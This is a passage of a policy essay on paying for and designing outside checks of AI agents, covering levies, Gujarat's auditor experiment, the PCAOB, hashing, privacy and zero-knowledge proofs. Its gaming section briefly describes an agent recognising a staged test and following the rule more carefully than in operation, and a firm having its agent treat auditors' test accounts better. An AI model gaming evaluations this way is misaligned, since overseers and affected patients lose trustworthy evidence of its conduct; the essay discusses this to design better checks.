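Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a more ambitious case for public funding. They argue that the cost of using an agent for a measurable task is falling towards the cost of computing, while the cost of checking the result still depends on human time. If a company's agents complete 1,000 tasks a day and people can check only 300, the company can rely on 300 results. The other 700 look like output, but Catalini and colleagues count them as hidden debt.

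A company that deploys unchecked agents keeps the savings, while other people bear part of the losses. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Trojan Horse" externality. It leads the hosting firm to underpay for verification, because the patient is the one who goes without £60. The dental chains also underpay, but they do so because they hope to read the findings for free.

They also model the cost of checking a task. In slightly simplified notation,

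cost = w × t / (S × χ(K))

where w is an expert's hourly pay, t is the number of hours until the outcome is known, S is the expert's skill, and χ(K) is a factor that grows with K, the stock of past failures and settled disputes. Suppose an expert with a skill of 1 earns $100 an hour and the outcome takes six hours. A newcomer with no library of past cases, for whom χ is 1, pays $600 per check. An established company whose library raises χ to 3 pays $200. Each check adds to the library, so the biggest company gets steadily cheaper to run and harder to compete with, which is why Catalini and colleagues see signs of a natural monopoly.

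They want governments to fund shared datasets, registries of outcomes, and common formats for audits and incident reports, so that companies stop repeating one another's mistakes. They also want subsidies for independent researchers who stress-test widely used systems and publish what they find.

The same paper advises companies to build private libraries of failures as a defence against competitors. That advice makes sense only if companies can keep the libraries to themselves, which makes the libraries club goods. The loss then comes mainly from shutting out people who could have used them at no extra cost, and the remedy is to require or pay companies to share them.

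The argument is theoretical and includes no estimate of how much checking is missing. It also treats checking as closely tied to human time, which fits judging whether a refusal was fair better than comparing two lists of refunds. Catalini and colleagues are wary of letting AI models take over the checking, because models with the same blind spots would miss the same faults.

### Customers, courts and insurers

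Some critics would say that customers already buy assurance and need no help from a public fund. Companies routinely pay for SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, which cover their security controls. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this market as mature. The clinic could insist on such a report before signing a contract.

But customers pay only for the answers they need. The clinic wants to know that its data is safe, and it may not care much if the agent is stingy with refunds. The patient does care, but she isn't the hosting firm's customer. The Philadelphia police weren't Anthropic's customers either when its model sent them a false tip. Public money would be wasted on reports that customers buy anyway, and the case for it is much stronger where the people at risk have no contract through which to demand a check.

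Liability could fill that gap in principle. A hosting firm that had to compensate everyone it harmed would pay for any check that saved it more than the check cost. Catalini and colleagues favour this approach and would require operators of highly autonomous agents to hold insurance or capital in proportion to the potential harm.

Liability works badly when each person's loss is small. Suppose a firm's agent wrongly refuses £60 to each of 1,000 patients, a total loss of £60,000, and only one patient in 50 bothers to claim. The firm expects to pay out £1,200, so it wouldn't pay £5,000 for a check that could have prevented the whole loss. Liability also depends on evidence, and Catalini and colleagues point out that insurers can't set a price without standard incident reports and auditable records. They add that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks.

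Insurers would still be a good choice to pay auditors, because an insurer loses money if its auditor is too lenient. But the insurer could keep the auditor's report private.

### What checking costs

Recording what an agent does takes little time or money. Tests of Aegis and Sello found that signing and logging an action takes milliseconds or less. A billion Sello receipts a day would fill about 170 terabytes in a year. MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* quotes an Amazon database price of $0.115 per gigabyte per month. At that price, keeping one copy of the receipts for a year would cost about $235,000, or less than a ten-thousandth of a cent each. Storing a transcript of two million tokens, at roughly four bytes a token, would cost about a cent a year.

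Reading the records is more expensive. The computing alone can cost a lot, and METR's model use in the Hugging Face investigation came to roughly $400,000. Skilled people are scarcer still. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluation of the most capable AI. They put METR at about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20, while the UK's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

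The budget of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors in the United States, gives an idea of what such people cost. The PCAOB budgeted $272.9 million for personnel in 2026 and expected to end the year with 817 staff (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*). That is about $334,000 each, or $1,500 per working day, assuming 220 working days a year. At this rate, the $100,000 check in the example would pay for one expert for about three months.

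Delay can be a bigger burden than the fee. Suppose a check takes three weeks and the hosting firm updates its agent on the first of each month. A check that starts that day would finish little more than a week before the firm replaces that version, and a full check of every version would cost $1.2 million a year. If the firm had to wait for approval each time, a correction to the refund fault would also reach patients three weeks late. Checking only what has changed would shorten the delay, as would releasing the update first and sampling the records afterwards.

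### Who pays for certificate logs

Certificate Transparency has been running since 2013, and companies and volunteers have supplied its public logs without a levy. Let's Encrypt both issues certificates and operates logs (McPherrin, 2025, *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*). It has a strong incentive to keep logs running because browsers can reject unlogged certificates.

MerkleMap, which runs a certificate search service, reports that Let's Encrypt put its yearly log costs at close to seven figures. MerkleMap disputes this and estimates that the database should cost no more than $200,000 a year on Amazon's cloud, or under $20,000 on dedicated machines. Either way, better software has made logs much cheaper. Let's Encrypt sponsored the development of Sunlight, a log design that needs fewer resources. Its designer, Valsorda, runs a free public Sunlight log through his firm with benjojo, who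 expected it to be around 50 times cheaper than established logs. Hardware, hosting and bandwidth cost about $10,000 a year, which presumably leaves out the two men's own time.

A sponsor paid once for an open tool that can lower the cost of every later log. This may be the best use of donations, because the tool is a public good even when a log that uses it is a service for its members.

Voluntary supply can depend on a few organizations, and volunteers can withdraw. Data from 2026 in the *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* suggest that most certificate authorities rely mainly on logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo, and that only Let's Encrypt spreads its certificates evenly. In January, Google announced that it was shutting down its copies of old logs (Boneff, 2026, *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors*). The data remained available because Valsorda had archived the logs at the Internet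 Archive.

Browsers require website certificates to be publicly logged, but nobody yet enforces a similar requirement for agents' receipts. If large payment companies refused requests from agents whose operators didn't help fund a log, operators would soon pay. Without such a rule, logs would depend on voluntary support, which can be scarce, as open-source software shows. In 2014, OpenSSL's foundation was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations, and only one person worked on the library full time. Google, Microsoft and other large companies pledged money only after the Heartbleed vulnerability was disclosed. Lasse Collin was maintaining XZ as an unpaid hobby when Jia Tan, who later inserted a backdoor, offered to help. Open checking tools could easily end up just as short of money and maintainers.

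### Choosing the checker in Gujarat

The easiest arrangement to set up is for the firm being checked to pay the verifier, but this has failed badly. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and securities built on risky mortgages ended up with top ratings.

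The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, the state required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they hired and paid. Auditors needed recertification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. Despite these rules, plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Taking the measurements properly at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

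Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
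- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning.
- In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched these repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the reductions mostly at the dirtiest plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% fall in emissions.

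Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement can't have come from using better auditors.

Because the plants got all four changes together, nobody can say how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. Higher pay alone wouldn't stop an auditor from taking a bribe, and repeat measurements would achieve less if auditors still won customers by being lenient. The new rules also didn't address existing limits in the law, and about 30% of the plants in each group submitted no report in the first year.

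In 2015 Gujarat extended a version of the scheme to the whole state. Plants still pay for their own audits, but the fee is fixed and software assigns the auditors at random. This suggests that having firms pay for their own audits does limited harm if they can't choose the auditor.

The same design could work for AI agents, with a second auditor rechecking a sample of the first one's cases. If 20% of reports were rechecked, an auditor who falsified five would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one rechecked. But rechecking would be harder than in Gujarat, where engineers could return to the same chimney within a couple of weeks and compare a number with a legal limit. An auditor of the clinic's agent can't go back and observe what it did in March, so she needs intact records, and two honest auditors might disagree about whether a refusal was fair. Drawing auditors at random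 also requires a large enough pool. Gujarat's experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year, far more than the few groups that now examine the leading AI companies.

### A levy on companies

Kalkar and colleagues would apply much the same principle to independent verification organisations. California's SB 813 passed in September 2026, but companies there can still decide whether to be checked. Kalkar and colleagues would require AI companies to pay into a common fund, starting with those that build the most capable models. An administrator independent of both the companies and the checkers would assign the work. A company could object to a checker because of a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but couldn't choose a replacement.

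Checkers would bid by submitting plans. A committee would reject the inadequate ones, then compare prices among the rest, which should prevent the underbidding that produced $200 audits in Gujarat. Checkers would be paid as they completed agreed stages, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Gujarat's accuracy bonus seems compatible with this, since it rewarded auditors for matching an independent measurement, whatever that measurement showed.

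The fund would have five accounts:

1. The checks themselves.
2. A protected reserve for repeating checks and investigating incidents.
3. Shared methods, training and support for new checkers.
4. Public reports of overall findings.
5. Administration, including appeals and financial audits.

The third and fourth accounts pay for public goods in the strict sense. The second resembles Gujarat's repeat measurements, and neither the companies nor the original checker could veto its use. Kalkar and colleagues set no percentages for the split, although it would matter a great deal. They all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a professional interest in evaluators being paid.

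They take the PCAOB as one of their models. Congress created it in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee* explains that most of its money comes from a compulsory charge on public companies and brokers. As PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes, companies pay in proportion to their size:

company's share = total charge × company's market value / combined market value of all the companies that pay

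Ho reports that the charge for 2026 was $306 million, of which public companies owed $280.3 million and brokers owed the rest. Umesh (2026) reports in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that the board has since approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, subject to clearance by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

The PCAOB shows that a compulsory charge can raise large sums every year. It is a weaker precedent for paying checkers, because the charge funds oversight of auditors, not the audits. American companies still choose and pay the firms that audit them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act left that out. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, but they decline to recommend a way of paying the auditors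 themselves because there is so little evidence on the alternatives.

### Four sources of money

| Who pays | Who usually chooses the checker | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checked firm | The firm | Needs no new institution, and whoever creates the risk bears the cost | The checker wants to be hired again |
| Companies together, through a levy | A fund or a random draw | No company can punish a checker by withholding its fee | Needs a law and an honest administrator |
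| Taxpayers | A public body | Can pay for work that benefits everyone, including people who buy nothing | Competes with all other public spending |
| Donors | The donor or the checker | Can start quickly, without a law | The donor may lose interest or have its own agenda |

Funding often comes from a mix of sources. AI evaluators now get most of their money from philanthropy and AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. Kalkar and colleagues describe the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from both the US government and the motor industry, and keeps its sponsors out of the review of its research. They also describe the trust through which Meta funds its Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. The trust started with $130 million for six years, which gave the board some security, but the board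 still relies on Meta to add money.

Different payers seem appropriate for different goods. Open tools and shared failure records benefit people far beyond the AI industry, so taxes and donations are a good way to fund them. A levy is a better way to fund checks on particular companies, which profit from the agents and know most about the risks. For a single complaint such as the patient's, the simplest rule would be for the operator to pay for the records search, because it chose how to keep the records.

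A levy can be more like a tax than it looks. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said that the PCAOB's charge "functions as a tax", in a statement quoted in Auditor Liability Bulletin's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) shows that automatic federal spending cuts apply to the board's budget, even though companies fund it. The cuts withheld $20.6 million for 2026.

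### Capture and small operators

Public bodies can fall under the influence of the industry they oversee, and critics can point to much in the PCAOB's recent history. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports that the new chair is a retired partner-level executive of EY, one of the largest audit firms. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. The board's approved budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026.

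None of this proves capture, because new administrations often replace the board, somebody who regulates auditors needs to understand auditing, and the PCAOB had been spending less than its budget for years. But it does show that a compulsory levy doesn't protect a regulator from political influence. Kalkar and colleagues would reduce the danger by having different people set the rules, approve the checkers and assign the checks. Publishing findings would also help, because outsiders could then see whether the checks had become more lenient. A fund would be worse than a checker that the company picks for itself only if the fund were quite thoroughly captured.

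The burden on small companies is a stronger objection. A check costing $100,000 would take 10% of the revenue of a firm with $1 million in sales, but 0.01% for a firm with $1 billion. Brundage and colleagues accept that some startups might abandon a product because they couldn't manage even a basic audit. Volunteers who publish open-source agent software may have no revenue at all.

A levy can deal with part of this. Public companies worth $75 million or less generally pay nothing towards the PCAOB, so larger companies cover the cost of overseeing their auditors. An AI fund could likewise use larger operators' money to pay for checks on small ones. Kalkar and colleagues would also limit compulsory checks to risky uses, so a model might need a check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. For open-source projects, the duty should fall on whoever runs the agent, because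 an audit of the code can't show what the operator tells it. An audit of OpenClaw's code, for example, could not have shown the instructions that the agent MJ Rathbun got from its operator.

Some checks need much less than three months of an expert's time. At the PCAOB's staff costs, a one-day comparison of refund records would come to about $1,500, or $5 for each of 300 clinics.

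## The secrecy objection

Operators often resist outside checks because their records are secret, and they are usually right that some of the contents are. Even a comparison of refund records that costs each clinic $5 shows an auditor what patients paid and got back. If a clinic's agent reads a patient's file before answering her email, and the same inbox holds a letter from a regulator, one transcript could affect four different interests.

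| In the transcript | Interest | When the need for secrecy could end |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's treatment notes and bank details | Privacy of users and bystanders | Perhaps never |
| The instructions for deciding refunds | Trade secrets | When the firm replaces them |
| A working password for the payment service | Security | When someone changes the password |
| The regulator's questions about certain refunds | Confidentiality of an investigation | When the investigation closes |

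Privacy is the strongest reason for keeping the record secret. The people in it didn't choose to have an agent checked, and nobody can take back their details after publication. Some are bystanders, such as a patient's husband whose illness she gives as her reason for cancelling. But privacy covers only information that could identify someone, so it doesn't justify hiding that the agent made 212 refunds in March.

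A firm might spend a year working out instructions that help an agent deal well with upset patients, and a rival who read one transcript could copy them in an afternoon. If that happened often, fewer firms would do the work. This is a good reason to keep the wording from rivals, but a poor one to keep a patient from learning the rule that decided her case, especially if the rule is to refuse everyone until they have asked three times.

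Agents' logs can contain passwords. *Soei* (2026) examined raw logs from 45 sessions of AI software work and found 1,326 records with strings that looked like credentials, spread over 16 sessions. Only 44 of these records were prompts typed by people, and the rest were the agents' messages and commands. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a complete log is a valuable target for thieves because it holds personal data and details of access tokens. Passwords don't help anyone judge an agent's conduct, so the software should remove them before it saves the record. *Soei*'s own log did this and had no matches, though such a filter might miss a password that looks like an ordinary word.

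Investigators need secrecy because a suspect who can read the file may destroy evidence or pressure witnesses, and because early suspicions are often wrong. They may also need to hide their tests from the company. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) criticises proposals for confidential audits that protect only the company, including one in which the company would view and approve all of the auditor's code. The need for secrecy covers the investigators' plans, sources and unproven suspicions, but not the log that the hosting firm would have kept anyway.

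### Publishing a hash first

If a record needs to stay secret only for a time, the firm can publish a hash of it now and the record itself later, as Anthropic does with security flaws. A regulator can use this method, called commit-and-reveal, to protect an investigation. She publishes a hash of the list of refunds she intends to check, gets the firm's log, and then reveals the list. The firm can't prepare for her sample, and the public can check that she didn't change the list after seeing the log.

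A dishonest firm could publish hashes of two different March logs and later reveal the more flattering one. To prevent this, the rules should allow only one numbered hash per month, published in a public register, and set a deadline for revealing the log that was hashed. Even then, the log may already have been false when the firm hashed it.

Hashing doesn't make personal data anonymous. Suppose a published hash covers a patient number, a date in March and a refund of between £0 and £80 in whole pounds. With 3,000 patients, the number of possible entries is

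3,000 × 31 × 81 = 7,533,000

A computer that tries ten million hashes a second would go through all of them in less than a second and find the one that matches. Staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, warned in 2024 that the same kind of guessing can recover a Social Security number from its hash within seconds. They cited the agency's case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service, in which the FTC alleged that BetterHelp had sent Facebook hashed email addresses, knowing that Facebook would work out whose they were. The danger depends on how unpredictable the content is, as the Spanish and EU data protection authorities (AEPD and EDPS) stress in *Introduction to the hash function as a personal data pseudonymisation technique* (2019).

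The usual remedy is a salt, a long random number that the firm adds to the entry before hashing:

c = H(salt ‖ entry)

A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try for each guess at the entry. When the firm later reveals the entry, it also reveals the salt. Each entry needs its own salt, because revealing a shared one would let people guess the other entries. European regulators still treat a salted hash as personal data, according to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), which summarises guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

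### What encrypted receipts leave readable

Encrypting receipts to the agent's owner, as in Sello, protects their contents even on a public log. The metadata, or information about the exchange, stays readable. Figuera lists three items in it: a number identifying the service's signing key, a reference computed from the agent's access token, and the address of the log.

The name of a service can itself be the secret, as when someone's personal agent books an appointment at an addiction clinic rather than a dental clinic. All receipts issued under one token have the same reference, so a stranger can list every service the agent used. Identifying the owner once, perhaps from a single purchase, then reveals whose list it is.

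A new token for each task would break up the list, although the service and the time would still be visible. Figuera also suggests private information retrieval, a way to look up an entry without revealing which one. This would hide the owner's searches from the log's operator, but anybody could still download the log and read the metadata.

In a report on responses to its blockchain guidelines, the EDPB (2026) confirmed that event logs and transaction receipts can be personal data if they help identify someone. The same reasoning probably applies to a public log of agents' receipts. According to PPC Land, the board also warned that even perfectly implemented encryption will eventually fail if a blockchain keeps the data forever. Publishing only the Merkle roots and storing the encrypted receipts elsewhere would be safer, but the owner would then have to trust whoever stores them not to lose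 any.

### Removing details and publishing totals

A firm that publishes a redacted record should also publish a statement of what it removed. For each redaction, a useful statement gives the kind of information removed, how much was removed, why, and who made the decision. It also covers whether the redaction affected the conclusions, as METR's report on the Hugging Face attack does.

Hashes can let readers check a redacted record for tampering. The firm hashes each field separately, using a different salt for each, combines the hashes into a Merkle tree, and publishes the root before anyone asks for the record. Later it reveals some of the fields and only the hashes of the rest. Readers can then recompute the root to confirm that the visible fields are unaltered and see how many are hidden.

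Removing names may not be enough to anonymise a transcript. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for consultation, gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. Similarly, a transcript that mentions a dental crown fitting at 8.30 on 14 March, cancelled because of a funeral, could identify the patient to her neighbours.

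Totals over many runs reveal less, but they aren't automatically safe either. If the clinic reports refunds of £9,640 for March and corrects this to £9,700 after a complaint, anyone who knows who complained learns that she got £60. Differential privacy, one of the remedies that *Authorization Architectures* suggests, adds random noise to the published figures. For any two sets of records that differ by one record, and any published result y, it guarantees that

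P(y from one set) ≤ e^ε × P(y from the other)

A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. With ε = 0.5, a standard method would change the clinic's count of 212 refunds by about two on average, which hardly matters for judging how often the agent issues refunds. But the same noise makes it impossible to verify that something never happened. If each transfer abroad is one record, a month with one forbidden transfer differs from a month with none by a single record. The published figure could then change a reader's odds between the two by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65.

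### Checkers under a duty of confidence

A checker with a legal duty of confidence can read the record itself. Kalkar and colleagues would have her write down in advance what she needs and why, and work in a "data vault" that restricts copying. If she mishandled the information, she could lose her licence. An impartial arbitration authority would settle disputes over access. If she still couldn't get information she needed, her report would have to say so. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid result, so a company couldn't pass by withholding records.

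The company and the body that oversees the checkers would get the full report, while the public would get a statement of the scope, result and limitations. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues similarly list information about AI companies' internal models that could go into either public documents or private reports to regulators.

The duty to provide records has to apply to whoever holds them. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside developer for data about its algorithmic system. When the state's auditor asked for the data, the agency failed to provide it completely and on time. The dental clinic would depend on its hosting firm in much the same way.

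The firm can reduce the risk by removing names before the checker sees the records. Under the European Data Protection Board's draft, data may be anonymous for one holder and personal for another. For example, a hospital could send an independent research institute excerpts from patients' records that the hospital can link to individuals but the institute can't. The Board warns that a contract forbidding re-identification should only supplement technical protection, since the parties may change or ignore it.

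Confidential checking has worked outside the laboratory. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes software from the nonprofit OpenMined that outside researchers used to study social media recommendations with the Christchurch Call and to evaluate advanced models with the UK's AI Safety Institute. Both projects examined algorithms or models, so they don't show how well the software would handle months of an agent's action records.

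### Checking without seeing the data

Protected hardware allows a public program to check private records. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes that people audit the program and register its hash before it runs on the private data. The hardware's attestation, or a zero-knowledge proof, then shows that the answer came from the registered version. Someone also has to vet the questions, because a program that returned the answer to "Did patient 5502 get a refund?" would disclose part of that patient's private record.

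A zero-knowledge proof can also show directly that an action followed a rule. *The Aegis Protocol* (2025), which has nothing to do with the Aegis gateway described earlier, gives a rule about who may handle which data. The agent has a clearance from 1 to 4, and the data has a classification from 1 to 4. The software turns the rule into equations that hold only if

clearance − classification ≥ 0

An agent with clearance 2 can't produce a valid proof for data in class 3, because 2 − 3 is negative. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) shows how to tie such a proof to a particular action. The public part of the proof includes commitments to the request and its context, while the data behind them stays private.

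*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Aegis Protocol was evaluated in a simulation that drew proof times from a statistical distribution instead of measuring them. A more fundamental weakness, which the paper calls the source-integrity gap, is that the proof assumes the committed data is true. If the hosting firm wrongly labels a patient's file as class 1, the proof will still pass.

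*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes letting an auditor confirm that a rerun of an agent gave nearly the same output, without showing her either output or the prompts. Because the proof covers only the comparison, not the model's whole calculation, proving takes under a second instead of about two minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model. The proof is designed to convince only the auditor, so she cannot pass it on as evidence. This suits a confidential investigation, but the public has to trust her account of the result.

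Each method leaves the public able to verify something different.

| Method | Interests it suits | What the public can verify | Whom it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash now, contents later | Security, investigations | After the reveal, that the contents haven't changed | Whoever wrote the record |
| Receipts encrypted to the owner | Privacy, trade secrets | That a certain service signed something by a certain date | The owner, to report the contents honestly |
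| Redaction with a statement | All four, if the cuts are small | The visible parts and the number of gaps | Whoever made the cuts |
| Statistics over many runs | Privacy, trade secrets | Whether the published figures fit together | Whoever counted |
| A bound checker | All four | Who checked, the stated scope and the declared gaps | The checker and whoever supplied the records |
| Protected hardware | Privacy, trade secrets | Which program gave the answer | The chipmaker and whoever supplied the records |
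| Proof that a rule was followed | Privacy, trade secrets | That the committed data satisfies the rule, if the proof is public | Whoever committed to the data |

### Showing that no patient data went abroad

Suppose the clinic and its hosting firm are in Britain, and their contract says that patient data must not leave the country. A patients' group asks whether the agent complied in March. The firm can't answer by publishing the agent's traffic, because the traffic contains the patient data.

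The claim first needs a definition. The definition should cover a support engineer opening the log from another country, and it should exempt emails to the patients themselves, since some patients' email providers will have servers abroad.

*DICOMPUTE* (2026), a proposal for spreading AI work across many machines, expresses this kind of rule as a formula. Let x(i, j) = 1 if request i goes to machine j, let D(j) be that machine's location, and let P(i) be the approved locations for the request. Then for every i and j,

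x(i, j) = 1 ⇒ D(j) ∈ P(i)

The rule has to hold during retries, monitoring, log collection and emergencies as well as in normal use. If the British model server fails and the software switches to a spare in Virginia, a single retry sent there breaks the rule. A checker can test for this by shutting down the main server and watching where the requests go.

Data can leak from an agent in more ways than from older software. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial company that replaced a rules engine with an agent. Customers' data then passed through two new places, a store of searchable documents and the model itself. The company swapped identifying details for placeholders before the text reached the model, and kept the key to the placeholders inside its own systems.

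*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) acknowledges that its developers' own agent software could, by default, let data out through calls to an outside model and through small programs that run during a session. To support a claim that records stay inside, the software would need a local model, tight limits on outgoing traffic, and a learning component that cannot change the code that tracks where data came from.

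The hosting firm therefore sends everything through one gateway, which has to recognise patient data. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) describes a tool that keeps an inventory of what an agent has read. Before the agent sends anything out, the tool compares the message with the inventory and lets it pass, asks for a less specific version or blocks it. If the gateway's log carried similar labels, the evidence could look like this.

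| Step | Evidence | Remaining point of trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The gateway logs each transmission | Destination, time, label and salted hash | The firm, that the labels are right and nothing bypassed the gateway |
| 2. The network provider counts outgoing connections | A second count to compare with the log | The provider, that it isn't helping the firm |
| 3. The firm publishes the log's root and number of entries | A fixed version of the March log | The witnesses to the public log |
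| 4. Suppliers state where their machines are | Contracts and site inspections | The suppliers, that they don't forward the data |
| 5. A bound checker reads a sample | A count of wrong labels | Her judgement and discretion |
| 6. A public program tests every entry inside protected hardware | A signed answer tied to the published root | The chipmaker and the program's reviewers |
| 7. The checker publishes her finding | The scope, the result and any gaps | The checker, for whatever outsiders can't repeat |

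In step 6 the firm could instead produce a zero-knowledge proof of the statement "I know a log with root R in which every entry labelled as patient data went to an approved location." That would remove only the chipmaker from the list. Step 4 is weaker than it looks, because ordinary attestation identifies the software a machine runs but not the building the machine is in.

The labels limit what the checker can conclude. Suppose the firm has labelled 20,000 of the log's 50,000 entries as free of patient data, so they may go anywhere. She reads a random 3,000 of them (15%) and finds no mistakes. If 20 of the 20,000 labels were wrong, the chance of her missing them all would be only about 4% (0.85²⁰). She can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 20 labels are wrong, but she can't conclude that all of them are right.

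An honest public finding would be that every recorded transmission labelled as patient data went to an approved location, and that fewer than about 20 of the others are likely to have contained patient data. The firm could support a stronger claim, one that hardly depended on the labels, by treating all traffic as patient data and sending nothing abroad except emails to patients. But it would then need British suppliers for everything, which may cost more than the checking.

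### How long to keep the evidence

The reasons for keeping records closed are also reasons to delete them. The longer the hosting firm keeps patients' complaints, the more time somebody has to steal them. The EDPB's draft notes that re-identification usually becomes easier over time, as techniques improve and more data becomes available to compare. A transcript that seems safe to publish now might identify people in ten years, and no one could recall the copies.

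EU data protection law requires organisations to erase personal data once they no longer need it and any legal retention period has passed. PPC Land reports that the blockchain guidelines make no exception for technology that can't delete data. If a system can't guarantee the right retention period, personal data shouldn't be stored on a blockchain.

A firm can delete an entry's contents without breaking the hash chain. If each entry has its own encryption key, the firm can destroy one key and make that entry unreadable, at least until someone breaks the encryption. If the firm instead uses a commitment scheme that hides its contents perfectly, it can delete the data and the salt, leaving a number that reveals nothing about anyone. Nobody can then use that number to prove what the entry said, so a patient who complains afterwards has lost her evidence.

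The clinic could keep full transcripts for as long as patients usually take to complain, then keep only the time, tool and outcome of each action. It should keep the full record of any disputed case until the dispute is over. The deletion dates should be public and fixed in advance, because a firm that could choose them case by case might delete records just before an audit.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks that "authorised parties" be able to reconstruct what an agent did, which would still allow the records to be closed to everyone else. The authorised parties need limits too. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. An auditor who collected the transcripts of 300 clinics would hold far more patient data than any one clinic, so it would be better for her to examine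 them where they are stored and take away only her findings.

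## The gaming objection

Suppose the hosting firm learns that an auditor tests its agent every February, using made-up cancellations from new email accounts. The firm could tell the agent to be generous to new accounts in February. The auditor would then see the agent follow the refund rule, and the agent's records would be intact and complete, but patients would be no better off.

Gaming a check means satisfying it without having the property the checker is looking for. Critics of outside verification argue that operators will game any check that matters. Once customers, insurers and regulators act on a result, operators have a reason to work on the result instead of the conduct being checked, so a pass may come to show little except that the operator is good at passing checks.

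Operators aren't the only ones who can do this.

| Who games the check | How it could happen at the clinic | A known case |
|---|---|---|
| The operator or developer | The firm has its agent treat the auditor's test accounts better than patients | Volkswagen's diesel software |
| The checker | The auditor overlooks unfair refusals so that the firm will hire her again | Pollution auditors in Gujarat |
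| The agent | The model infers that a cancellation is a test and follows the rule more carefully than usual | Models that recognise staged evaluations |

Gaming by a firm and gaming by an agent also need different remedies. Fines may deter a firm, and random assignment and flat fees made Gujarat's auditors more truthful. But these measures don't make a model behave the same way in operation as in a test, and an agent may game the test even when everyone at the firm hosting it is honest.

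### Volkswagen on the road

Regulators in the United States and Europe used to approve new cars based only on laboratory tests. Technicians drove the car on rollers, following a published pattern of speeds, and measured its exhaust. The main American pattern takes just over 31 minutes and covers 11 miles. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that publishing the pattern lets an independent party repeat the test fairly. But it also lets manufacturers know exactly when their cars need to be clean.

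The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid a team at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars in ordinary traffic. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them over five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and hills. California's regulator also ran two of the cars through the official test in its laboratory. The American limit for nitrogen oxides, the pollutants at issue, was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

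| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Second Volkswagen | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Third car | Not part of the laboratory test | At or below the limit on most routes, about 10 times the limit on hilly rural roads |

The report's summary didn't name the carmakers. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two worst cars. The team also drove the second Volkswagen almost 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, and it averaged 0.26 grams per kilometre, roughly 16 times its laboratory result.

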